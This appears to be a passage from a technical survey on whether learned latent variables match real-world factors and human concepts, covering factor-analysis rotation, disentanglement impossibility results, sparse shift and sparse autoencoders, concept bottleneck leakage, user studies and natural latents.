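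A pragmatist could answer that a narrow test can be fixed by broadening it, and that testing on changed data requires no theory of causes. The two sides may not be far apart in practice, since a theory of what could go wrong also helps in choosing which changes to test. For example, a tool that predicts the invented review classifier's decisions from topic would pass a test on current reviews but fail once customers' tastes changed. Testing on reviews written after the change would reveal the problem, but someone would first have to think of collecting them. Swapping the topic coordinate between two existing reviews would reveal it immediately, because the classifier's output would not change.

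## When does a latent variable match a factor in the world?

Intervening on a vector shows how it affects a network's output, but not whether it matches a factor in the world, such as the colour of a photographed object. That match depends on what produced the data. Quite different sets of factors can produce exactly the same data, so a model can describe the data well without recovering the factors that produced them. Many researchers had hoped that if a few factors produced the data, a model that learned to describe the data compactly would rediscover them, ideally with one coordinate for each.

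### Factor analysis

Psychologists met this problem early in the twentieth century, when Charles Spearman developed factor analysis to study why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The method treats a person's test scores x as weighted sums of a few unobserved factors z, plus noise:

x = Bz + ε.

The table B holds the weights, called loadings. Researchers usually name a factor after the tests that have high loadings on it.

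Suppose four tests depend on two independent factors, verbal and mathematical ability. The last two columns below describe the same scores with the factors rotated by 45 degrees. The new factors are the sum and difference of the two abilities, each divided by √2.

| Test | Verbal | Mathematical | General | Words over numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Reading | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
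| Algebra | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.71 | −0.42 |
| Geometry | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.71 | −0.42 |

Both descriptions give every person the same scores. A researcher who found the first would report two separate abilities, while one who found the second would report general ability and a leaning towards words. Any other angle would fit equally well.

Spearman called the factor common to all mental tests *g* and suggested that it reflected differences in "mental energy". Louis Thurstone extended the method to several factors in the 1930s and preferred rotations with "simple structure", in which each test loads on only a few factors. Simple structure makes factors easier to name, but the scores don't show that it makes them real. A name like "general ability" describes which tests go together without explaining why. VanderWeele observes in *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis* that people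 often read a factor as a single variable with its own causal effects, which the statistics have not established.

Even the number of factors can be uncertain. VanderWeele and Batty (2020), in *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects*, consider two distinct factors, at least one of which affects the other over time. In many settings, a single factor eventually accounts for all the correlations. For instance, if poor sleep and low mood make each other worse, factor analysis of a survey that measures both only once might yield one factor, "distress", even though a treatment could target either.

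### Why the data cannot choose

The rotation works when the factors follow normal distributions, as Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, show for any number of them. With two independent standard normal factors, the joint density is

p(z1, z2) = (1/2π) exp(−(z1² + z2²)/2).

If z1 and z2 are independent standard normals, rotating them by 45 degrees gives u1 = (z1 + z2)/√2 and u2 = (z1 − z2)/√2. Since u1² + u2² = z1² + z2², the density of the new pair has the same formula, so u1 and u2 are also independent standard normals. Suppose a program draws shapes, using z1 for the colour and z2 for the size. A second program could start from u1 and u2, rotate them back and draw the same shapes, so nobody could tell which program had made the pictures, however many they saw.

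Factors that aren't normally distributed can avoid this problem if the data are weighted sums of them. For example, two independent factors spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square, and rotating them by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond. At the diamond's left and right corners, where the rotated coordinate u1 is extreme, the other coordinate u2 must be close to zero, so u1 and u2 are not independent. Independent component analysis uses this loss of independence under rotation to recover non-normal factors, up to their order and scale.

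Pixel values depend non-linearly on factors such as colour and size. In 1999, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that knowing the factors are independent is generally not enough to recover them if the data can be any non-linear function of them. For example, suppose we have two independent factors spread evenly between 0 and 1. We replace each value with the point at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert back to percentiles. The new factors are also independent and evenly spread. The pair (0.5, 0.5) stays the same, but (0.9, 0.5) becomes (0.82, 0.82), so changing only the first old factor changes both new ones.

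### Disentanglement

The modern form of the old hope is disentanglement. The usual idea, according to Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, is that a change in one factor of the world should change only one coordinate of the learned code. Most attempts used variational autoencoders, whose encoder produces a distribution of possible codes for each input instead of a single code. One of them, the β-VAE, minimises

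reconstruction error + β × KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

Here q(z | x) is the distribution of codes for the input x, p(z) is a fixed distribution with independent coordinates, and KL measures how far q(z | x) is from p(z). A larger β pushes the codes harder towards independence. But the rotated factors are independent too, so independence alone can't distinguish the true factors from them.

To measure disentanglement, researchers use pictures that a computer has generated from known factors, such as shape and position. One measure, the mutual information gap, finds the two coordinates that carry the most information about a factor and computes

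(I1 − I2) / H,

where I1 and I2 are the amounts of information they carry and H is the total information in the factor. If the factor holds 2 bits and the two coordinates carry 1.6 and 0.4 bits, the gap is 0.6. A different measure, modularity, checks whether each coordinate carries information about at most one factor. A code that stores colour twice, in two coordinates that hold nothing else, has perfect modularity but no gap for colour. "One coordinate per factor" can therefore mean different things. Of the six measures that Locatello and colleagues compared, modularity was the one that did not agree with the rest.

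### The impossibility theorem

Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee disentanglement from unlabelled data alone. If z consists of two or more independent factors, so that its density is p(z) = p(z1) × … × p(zd), then infinitely many reversible functions f give f(z) exactly the same distribution as z, even though every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z almost everywhere. The percentile trick gives one such function.

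A method that uses only the data can't distinguish a world with factors z from one with factors f(z). If its code has one coordinate for each factor in z, the same code completely mixes the factors in f(z). Hyvärinen and Pajunen had already shown that the factors were not identifiable. The new theorem added an explicit way to construct alternative factors that are completely entangled with the original ones.

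*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem holds even with infinite data, because the two worlds produce the same distribution of observations. The theorem assumes independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expected it to extend to dependent ones. It also concerns methods that must work whatever process produced the data. Real processes may have structure that a particular model happens to favour. Researchers call such preferences inductive biases. These biases have to pick out one solution and also suit the data, or the model will learn the wrong factors.

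The team then tested whether the biases of existing methods were good enough. They trained six kinds of variational autoencoder on seven sets of pictures, at six regularisation strengths and with 50 random seeds each, for a total of 12,600 models. The seed fixes the random numbers used in training, including the starting weights. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. Method and strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the seed, and models with poor settings often scored higher than models with good settings when they had a better seed.

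Some of the models separated the factors well, but the team found no reliable way to pick them out without labels. Reconstruction error and similar scores predicted this separation poorly. Settings chosen for their high score on one data set did at least as well as a random choice in 80.7% of trials when the data set and the measure stayed the same. The figure fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9% when the measure changed as well.

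As regularisation increased, the coordinates of codes drawn at random from the encoder's distributions became less correlated, as the methods were designed to achieve. But in practice researchers use the mean of each distribution as the code, and for most of the methods the coordinates of the mean became more correlated. The team had fixed the range of settings in advance, so some methods might have scored higher with other settings, but finding those would have required the labels that the methods were meant to do without.

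### What breaks the tie

Factors are identifiable if the data and assumptions determine them, up to harmless differences such as order and scale. Causal representation learning studies when factors can be identified, including factors that affect one another. Moran and Aragam describe two general strategies: restricting the model and collecting data from different settings.

One restriction requires every factor to have at least two "anchor features", measurements that depend on that factor alone. A vocabulary test that required no mathematical ability would be an anchor for verbal ability, but rotating the factors would make the test depend on both factors. None of the four tests in the example is an anchor, since each depends on both abilities.

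Data from different settings can distinguish the real factors from rotated ones without anchors. Suppose each picture has an auxiliary label for which of two factories made the object in it. Colour and size both have a variance of 1 in the first factory, but in the second, colour has a variance of 4 and size still has a variance of 1. The rotated factors are independent in the first factory but have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in the second, so only colour and size are independent in both. The label makes it possible to identify the factors even though it doesn't describe them, as long as it marks a change in how they vary and they stay independent of each other.

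Interventions can also help match latent variables to factors that are not independent. In an experiment called Perturb-Seq, biologists use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disrupt or activate one gene at a time and measure how active the other genes become in single cells. The latent factors are groups of genes that act together. If an edit changes the activity of one group but not another, the data show the two groups varying separately, which might never happen in unedited cells.

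Changes in a model's behaviour are another source of evidence. *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, by Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, gives the hypothetical example of a language model that predicts from a short biography whether someone earns a six-figure salary. It tends to predict yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for accountants its prediction depends on gender. Male and female accountants form two behaviour classes that differ in only one concept. If every concept has such a pair of classes, and a simple formula links the concepts to behaviour, the paper's method provably recovers the concepts.

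In one test with artificial data, an ordinary autoencoder scored 1.0 for how much information its code held about the two true factors and 0.0 for how well it separated them. Both factors could be fully decoded from the code, but no single coordinate corresponded to either. The new method scored 1.0 for information and 0.90 for separation. It finds only concepts that influence the behaviour under study, so it would miss a factor in the world that the model does not use.

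### Sparse shift autoencoders

Paired samples can replace labels and interventions if only some of the factors change within each pair. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" each involve five concepts but differ in only three.

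The method assumes that a latent vector h is a linear function of the concepts c, so that h = Ac. The difference between the vectors of two texts is then

h′ − h = A(c′ − c),

and every concept that stays the same drops out. The method trains an autoencoder on these differences, minimising the reconstruction error while limiting the average number of non-zero entries in the code. An ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) also favours sparse codes, but for the vectors themselves instead of for the changes between them.

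Without the limit, the method recovers the changes only up to an arbitrary linear mixture, such as a rotation. The limit removes this freedom. Suppose half the pairs differ only in sentiment and the other half only in topic. If each concept has its own coordinate, every code has one non-zero entry. Rotating the codes by 45 degrees makes both entries non-zero for every pair, so the limit rules out this rotation.

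The guarantee needs several conditions besides linearity:

- The directions of the changing concepts must be linearly independent, so the vector needs at least as many coordinates as there are changing concepts.
- For each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed must between them include changes in all the others.
- The sizes of the changes must vary continuously.
- The limit must equal the true average number of changes per pair.

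If sentiment and topic always change together, the second condition fails. When they change by unrelated amounts, the correct code has two non-zero entries for every pair, but so does almost any mixture of the two, so sparsity does not favour the correct one. When they change in a fixed proportion, the data contain only one direction, running from "unfavourable airline review" to "favourable restaurant review". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues use sentiment and topic to illustrate this limit on the method. In such data, the method identifies neither concept separately, and steering along the result would change both.

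Correlation between factors does not necessarily prevent a latent variable from matching one of them. In the invented review classifier, sentiment and topic agree in 90% of reviews. Two reviews picked at random differ only in sentiment 9% of the time, only in topic 9% of the time, and in both 41% of the time. The correct code therefore needs an average of 0.09 + 0.09 + 2 × 0.41 = 1.00 non-zero entries. If the strength of each concept varied continuously, the rotated code would need two entries whenever anything changed, for an average of 1.18, so the limit would exclude it.

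But in the classifier, both coordinates can only be +1 or −1, so whenever both change, they change by equal amounts and one of the rotated entries is zero. The rotated code needs 2 × 0.18 + 0.41 = 0.77 entries, fewer than the correct one. Sparsity would therefore favour a mixture, which is why the guarantee requires the size of changes to vary continuously.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues tested the method on the small language model Gemma-2-2B. They matched coordinates to concept labels and averaged the correlations, so a score of 1 means a perfect match. The table compares the method with Gemma Scope, a collection of ready-made SAEs, and with linear probes, which used the labels.

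| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Gemma Scope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The first two rows use small sets of single words designed for the test. In the second row, two concepts vary across the data but only one changes within any pair, the kind of variation the theory requires, and the advantage over the SAE is largest there. On the four real data sets, the gains are smaller and the probes do better. The theory also assumes that the code has exactly one coordinate for each changing concept. Adding more coordinates substantially reduced the match with the labels but made steering more accurate, so better identification does not always mean better control.

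### Recovering only chosen concepts

A language model's text may depend on an enormous number of factors, and few people need all of them. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) therefore try to recover only a chosen set. They treat a simple concept as a direction a in a latent space. An observation with latent vector z has the value a·z for that concept. A researcher starts with a general collection, such as pictures of many objects, and filters it for each concept, for instance by keeping only the dark red objects.

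The filter may be noisy. If b is the value it aims for and q describes the noise, then Bayes' theorem gives

p(z | kept) / p(z) ∝ q(b − a·z).

The right-hand side depends on z only through the value of the concept. A classifier that learns to tell the filtered pictures from the general ones estimates this ratio, so it provides information about the concept even if the rest of the latent space remains unknown. For example, red pictures may contain more apples than usual, but an apple and a car that are equally red have the same ratio. That would change if the people who filtered the pictures applied the word "red" more readily to apples than to cars.

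The method can recover the values of n concepts, up to order, scale and a constant shift, from only n + 2 sufficiently varied data sets, including the unfiltered one. Most earlier guarantees in causal representation learning needed about as many data sets as there are latent dimensions. For three concepts in a space of 1,000 dimensions, the method needs five data sets instead of about 1,000.

The method requires less because it does not discover concepts on its own. Someone must first think of a concept and collect examples of it, so the results depend on which concepts people choose. Rajendran and colleagues also do not assume that z is the mechanism that actually produced the data, only that the chosen concepts are linear in some latent space.

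### Different seeds, different features

Ordinary SAEs use neither pairs nor filtered data, so they may or may not settle on a unique set of features in a given case. Researchers can test this by training the same SAE twice with different random seeds. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) counted two features as shared if they were each other's best match and had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, both in what activates them and in what they contribute to the reconstruction. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Smaller SAEs trained on Pythia 160M shared 42%, and even across nine runs, about 35% of one run's features appeared in no other run.

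Many of the unshared features had poor labels, but some had very good ones. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 on a detection test. Its counterpart in another run responded to short groups of letters inside longer words. A readable feature can therefore be missing from an equally valid run. Agreement between runs was higher for an older type of SAE with a different sparsity penalty, and lower for larger dictionaries.

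The disagreement may be less serious than these percentages suggest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. That is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, but the model was different, the dictionary was smaller, and features were matched only by their contribution to the reconstruction. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

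Removing the unstable features did much less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing the stable ones, even though the team removed four times as many to make up for their being active less often. The unstable features' labels also more often described surface patterns such as parts of words.

Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they occupied much the same subspace in every run. Each SAE seems to have learned its own axes within that subspace, just as different psychologists could choose different rotations of the same ability factors. The unstable directions effectively filled about 60% of the dimensions, so their subspaces would overlap considerably by chance. Better evidence comes from a classifier trained to recognise one run's unstable features by their directions, which worked nearly as well on another run.

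*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that two SAEs with the same dictionary can activate different features for the same vector. For example, if the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and two can be active at once, the vector (2, 1) equals both 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) and 1·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1). One SAE could activate the second feature and the other the third, with no difference in the reconstruction. The problem becomes much smaller if features that occur together point in sufficiently different directions. Nelson and colleagues modified a standard SAE based on this idea, which made it more stable and improved its reconstructions.

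Stability between runs is a prerequisite for finding true concepts, because a method that gives incompatible answers must be wrong some of the time. But a stable method can also give the same wrong answer every time. For example, principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, would always describe the four ability tests in terms of general ability and a leaning towards verbal skill, even if verbal and mathematical ability had produced the scores.

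### Can a latent variable be a cause?

All these methods look for latent variables that match the factors behind the data. One could object that a latent variable is never a cause of the data in the first place. A generative model with a latent variable z assigns data the probability

p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz.

Training fits p(x) to the data, but the formula doesn't require z to be what produced the data. A handwritten digit in a data set came from a person, a pen and a scanner, but a model can generate convincing digits without representing any of them. In diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise, the latent variables may be pure noise. And an encoder computes its code from a photograph that already exists, so the code can't have caused the photograph.

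A latent code can correspond to a cause of an image even though the code didn't produce the image, just as a thermometer's reading corresponds to a room's temperature without warming the room. For example, a coordinate may track where a cup was when the picture was taken. The cup's position helped produce the pixels, which would have been different if the cup had been elsewhere. Whether a particular coordinate tracks such a cause has to be tested, and calling the model "generative" is no evidence that it does.

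A stricter version of the objection is that even the cup's position only summarizes where its particles are, and only the particles cause anything. By that standard, blood pressure would not cause strokes, although doctors prevent strokes by lowering it. A more useful standard is whether changing the summary has roughly the same effect however someone changes it. The cup's position meets this standard because the pixels shift in the same way whether a hand or a motor moves the cup.

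The general factor fails this test if verbal and mathematical ability produced the scores. Raising either ability by 1 raises the general factor by 0.71, but the algebra score rises by 0.2 if the increase is in verbal ability and by 0.8 if it is in mathematical ability.

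## Interpretable to whom, and in whose concepts?

A latent variable can match a factor in the world and still mean nothing to the person using it. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) argue that a representation is interpretable only relative to a particular person, and that its coordinates have to match that person's concepts. They give the example of an apple, which looks ripe because of biological processes that few shoppers could name. A coordinate that tracked one of those processes perfectly would not help most shoppers, who think in terms of redness instead.

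### The name-transfer game

Marconato and colleagues include the person in their causal model. Factors in the world produce an observation, such as a photograph. The network turns the photograph into a latent vector, and the person turns the same photograph into their own concepts, such as colour and shape. People's concepts differ. A doctor may need the word "intraepithelial", which means nothing to most patients, and a colour-blind person can't see some of the colour differences in the photograph. Concept labels collected from other people may therefore not match the concepts of the person who will read the explanation.

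To find out whether a vector's coordinates match someone's concepts, imagine giving that person a set of knobs, one for each concept, and a display of the coordinates. Turning the "size" knob makes the object in the picture larger and changes nothing else. If one coordinate responds in an orderly way, and responds to no other knob, the person can call it "size". The formal version has two conditions:

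1. Each coordinate depends on only one of the person's concepts. While that concept stays fixed, forcing the others to change does not move the coordinate.
2. As the concept increases, the coordinate on average only rises or only falls.

The first condition is equivalent to disentanglement, which is not enough by itself. Suppose a coordinate takes the values 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4 for objects of sizes 1 to 5. It depends on size alone, and a lookup table could recover the size exactly. But someone who had seen only the first three sizes could not predict the coordinate's value for the fourth. If the coordinate were (size − 3)², it would still be disentangled but would have the same value for the smallest and largest objects.

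Some concepts can't be matched to a single coordinate that rises or falls with them. A network might store an object's position as an angle and a distance, while the person thinks of horizontal and vertical position. Marconato and colleagues therefore also allow groups of coordinates to match groups of concepts, provided the person can follow the transformation. Which transformations a person can follow is a psychological question that needs user studies.

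They accept that perfect alignment with a person's concepts does not guarantee understanding, since people can be inattentive or overwhelmed. They also accept that small mismatches do little harm. Alignment is separate from an explanation's faithfulness to the network. In the invented review classifier, the topic coordinate would pass the knob test perfectly even though the classifier ignores it.

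### Reaching the same answer as the model

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, define interpretability by the conclusions a person reaches. Let m be the model, h the person's own reasoning, and τ a translation from the model's variables into the person's terms. The model is interpretable to that person if, for every input x,

h(τ(x)) = τ(m(x)).

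They call it inference equivariance when translating the input and then reasoning about it gives the same result as running the model and translating its output. In their example, a model receives two features of a pictured digit, which translate as "is a one" and "is red", and its output translates as "is even". For one picture the features are (0, 0) and the output is 1. A person who reads "not a one, not red", and knows that every digit is a zero or a one, also concludes that the digit is even.

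Interpretability therefore comes in degrees. The manager who goes by sentiment alone agrees with the review classifier on 99% of reviews. Someone who learned the whole formula and called h3 "the blip" would agree with it every time, even though nobody can recognise a blip by reading a review. Under the name-transfer game, h3 would not count as interpretable, because none of the person's knobs moves it in an orderly way.

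Checking the definition directly is usually impossible. A picture of 100 black or white pixels, for example, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If the output depends on the picture only through ten yes-or-no concepts, there are 1,024 cases to check. Even agreement on all 1,024 does not prove that the names are right. In an example from Barbiero and colleagues, a model's variables for "one" and "zero" have swapped names and its later reasoning makes up for it, much like the swap of dogs and cats in natural language autoencoders. Only extra evidence, such as labelled examples of each concept, can reveal the swap.

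Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, set out three requirements for a user with limited time and a fixed vocabulary. The model's score for a concept must move in the same direction as the user's judgement. The output must depend only on the concepts. The rule connecting the concepts to the output must be simple enough for the user, which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions. Models built around human concepts most often fail the second requirement.

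### Concept bottleneck models

Instead of looking for meaning in a finished network, researchers can train one layer to hold concepts they have chosen. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks of the form

ŷ = f(g(x)),

where g turns an input x into a score for each concept and f predicts the answer ŷ from those scores alone. For a photograph of a bird, the scores might be for "striped wing" and "black bill", and the answer would be the species. A user can read the scores and correct a wrong one, and f then recomputes its answer.

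There are three common ways to train the two parts. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's scores. In joint training, both learn together by minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts.

The scores can contain information beyond the concepts they are named after, which researchers call leakage. Suppose every bird of species A scores 0.90 for "striped wing" and every bird of species B scores 0.70. Both species have striped wings, so a person reads both scores as "yes", and the concept predictions are all correct. But f can use a cut-off of 0.80 to tell the two species apart every time.

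*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the answer, c is the yes-or-no value of the concept, ĉ is the score, and H is the remaining uncertainty. If the two species are equally common, "yes" leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the species and the score leaves none, so 1 bit has leaked. Leakage can also make a correct intervention harmful. If a user confirms that a bird of species B has striped wings by setting the score to 1, the score passes the cut-off and the model changes its answer to species A.

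### Experiments on leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage with models that graded osteoarthritis from X-rays using only one of ten clinical concepts at a time. Jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the concept. A predictor that received the true value of the same concept did worse, with errors of 0.59 to 0.80. The jointly trained models' concept scores must have carried information about the grade that the concepts themselves did not. Sequentially trained models came much closer to the predictor that received true values, with the same error on one concept and slightly lower errors on the other nine.

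Margeloiu and colleagues also produced maps of which pixels influenced each concept in photographs of birds. The maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, whether training was joint or independent. They caution that such maps may not suit this kind of model.

Joint training is an obvious way for extra information to get into the concept scores, but Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found substantial leakage without it. They used handwritten digits with two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The correct value of both concepts was therefore always "no", which gives no information about whether a digit is odd or even. They trained the concept network before introducing the odd-or-even task. A second network that received only the concept scores still classified 69% of digits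 correctly as odd or even, where guessing would give 50%.

The scores leak because they depend on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so each score also gives the image's approximate position among the other images. The "is a 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the main axis of variation in the data, and position along that axis alone predicted whether the digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy. Even meaningless concepts, defined by random boundaries, leaked in the same way.

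In another test, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. The best possible AUROC from the true signs of those two numbers is 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its scores for the two named numbers also carried information about the third. When Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model a spare coordinate for the missing concept, that coordinate did not reliably encode it. Removing correlations between the concept representations did not stop leakage either.

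Rounding each concept score to yes or no removes the most direct route for leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that rounding reduced accuracy to about 50% on two artificial tasks whose concepts carried no information about the answer. But many rounded concepts together can still leak information, because each one shows which side of a boundary an image is on, and enough boundaries locate the image quite precisely.

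Low leakage does not show that a model uses its concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) introduced two scores. One measures how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the true concepts do, and the other measures how much more they reveal about each other. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both to four designs, with one training run each:

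| Design | Leakage about the answer | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

A concept embedding model gives each concept a whole vector, which leaves more room for other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argued that these models tend to leak more, and the table's results support this. The energy-based model has almost no leakage, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so its concepts could be perfectly accurate without explaining its answers.

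### Can leakage be useful?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales must either make mistakes or get the missing information through another concept. On a set of bird photographs, models that restricted leakage lost more accuracy when they had fewer concepts. The paper proposes training the model to also answer well after a user has set every concept to its true value. Leakage can then add information without making corrections harmful, and Espinosa Zarlenga calls such leakage benign.

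*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reduced leakage and raised accuracy on three benchmarks by limiting how much the concepts can retain about the input. This result is compatible with the claim that leakage helps when concepts are scarce, though it seems to be evidence against it. One of the benchmarks was the same set of bird photographs, where every bird of a species has the same 112 concept labels. With that many labels, little information about the species may be missing.

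Benign leakage would solve the problem of corrections in the striped-wing example, but it wouldn't make the scores easier to read. A user who sees "striped wing: yes" for both species still can't tell why the model separates them. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this but argues that an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain any model's answers. That is a good defence of the model's design, but it gives users no reason to treat the listed concepts as a full explanation.

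### Tests with people

None of these experiments measured whether people understood the concepts. In 2021, Andrew Ross, Finale Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed a direct test for models that generate images, called interactive reconstruction. A participant tries to reproduce a target image by moving sliders that change a generated image, with one slider for each coordinate of the latent vector. The test needs no labels. It reverses the name-transfer game, in which people change the picture and watch the coordinates.

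On artificial images, performance on this task separated disentangled models from entangled ones much more reliably than the baseline tests did. On real images of handwritten digits, it also separated methods that researchers had believed, without evidence, to differ in interpretability. Small studies in which participants thought aloud agreed with larger online experiments. These results support disentanglement as an aid to understanding, at least when there are few enough coordinates for people to try them all, which is not the case for the thousands in a language model's residual stream.

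A larger study in 2023, by Roland Zimmermann and colleagues, tested single units in nine image models. Participants saw some images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. Across more than 130,000 responses, units were no easier to interpret in larger models or in models trained on more data, and none of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). Participants did not have to name what they saw, so they could do well by recognizing a pattern they had no word for.

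### Concepts without names

A model may rely on a concept that no human has yet formed. In work first released in 2023 and published in 2025, Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. They searched for sparse directions in its latent vectors that separated the lines of play it preferred from worse lines it had considered.

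Many directions could do this by accident, so they kept a concept only if another AI system could learn it from example positions and it contained information missing from human games. The first requirement guards against directions that mean nothing outside the original network, and the second excludes concepts chess players already know.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve positions chosen to illustrate the concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four did better on new positions for the same concepts. This suggests that people can learn to use part of a latent vector before anyone has a label for it. However, the study was small and had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. A grandmaster could also find better moves without having formed the same concept as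 the program. Even if all four did learn AlphaZero's concepts, most players would still be unable to.

John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed in 2025 that people and models share new words for concepts that existing language lacks. To add a word to a language model, researchers train one new token embedding on examples of the concept and leave all other weights unchanged. In an early demonstration, a new word controlled the length of the model's answers.

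In later experiments, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain their new words, then tested each explanation by putting it into a prompt in place of the word. Some successful explanations contained "machine-only synonyms", the team's term for words that had the intended effect on the model but seemed unrelated to the concept to a human reader. A new word can therefore control a model without being interpretable. For it to be interpretable, people also need to learn when it applies, as the grandmasters tried to do with AlphaZero's positions.

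### Who chooses the variables?

If interpretability depends on a person's concepts, the results of causal tests may too, because someone has to choose which variables to test. The essay *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* argues that no formal method can make or check this choice. In an example it borrows from the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán, the question "does obesity cause death?" has no definite answer until somebody specifies how, and over what period, a person's weight would change. A claim that part of a language model "causes truthfulness" leaves similar questions open. "Helpfulness" and "helpfulness that creates no legal liability for the provider" are different variables, and an experiment on one does not answer the same question about the other.

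The essay recommends defining each variable in ordinary language, using a language model to apply the definition to texts, and having people check a sample of the results. It also recommends that researchers publish the labelling procedure with their code, so that others can dispute or refine the definition. This makes the variable reproducible, though other variables could also be reasonable choices.

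The argument is right about how an investigation starts but applies less to how it ends. A researcher is free to choose x + y as a variable and hypothesize that a network computes it before adding z. Once the researcher has also fixed where to look and which maps to allow, the network's outputs after a swap do not depend on anyone's preferences, and they may contradict the hypothesis.

### Natural latents

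Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when two observers with different concepts can be sure of translating between them. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X1 and X2, but explain them with different latent variables. Each of their variables must account for the whole connection between the two parts. That is, once its value Λ is known, X1 and X2 are independent:

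P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) · P(X2 | Λ).

This condition is called mediation. Alice's variable is a *natural latent* if it also meets a second condition, redundancy, which requires that either part alone is enough to work out its value:

Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2).

The theorem is that Alice can guarantee her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

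In one direction of the proof, Bob can use X1 itself as his latent variable, because X1 and X2 are independent once X1 is known. If Alice's variable has to be a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of X1, and by the same argument it must be a function of X2. In the other direction, suppose X1 and X2 each reveal Alice's variable. Bob's variable has to account for everything X1 and X2 have in common, so it must determine the value of Alice's.

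Temperature in a container of gas is an example. Any large enough region of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed states of well-separated regions are almost independent. An observer who predicts the gas equally well and accounts for what the regions share must therefore have something from which the temperature can be calculated, even if they have no word for temperature.

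The guarantee still holds approximately when the two conditions have small errors. In a worked example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and records whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch. The second batch nearly always gives the same result, so knowing it leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the recorded result. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the recorded result to within about 0.12 bits.

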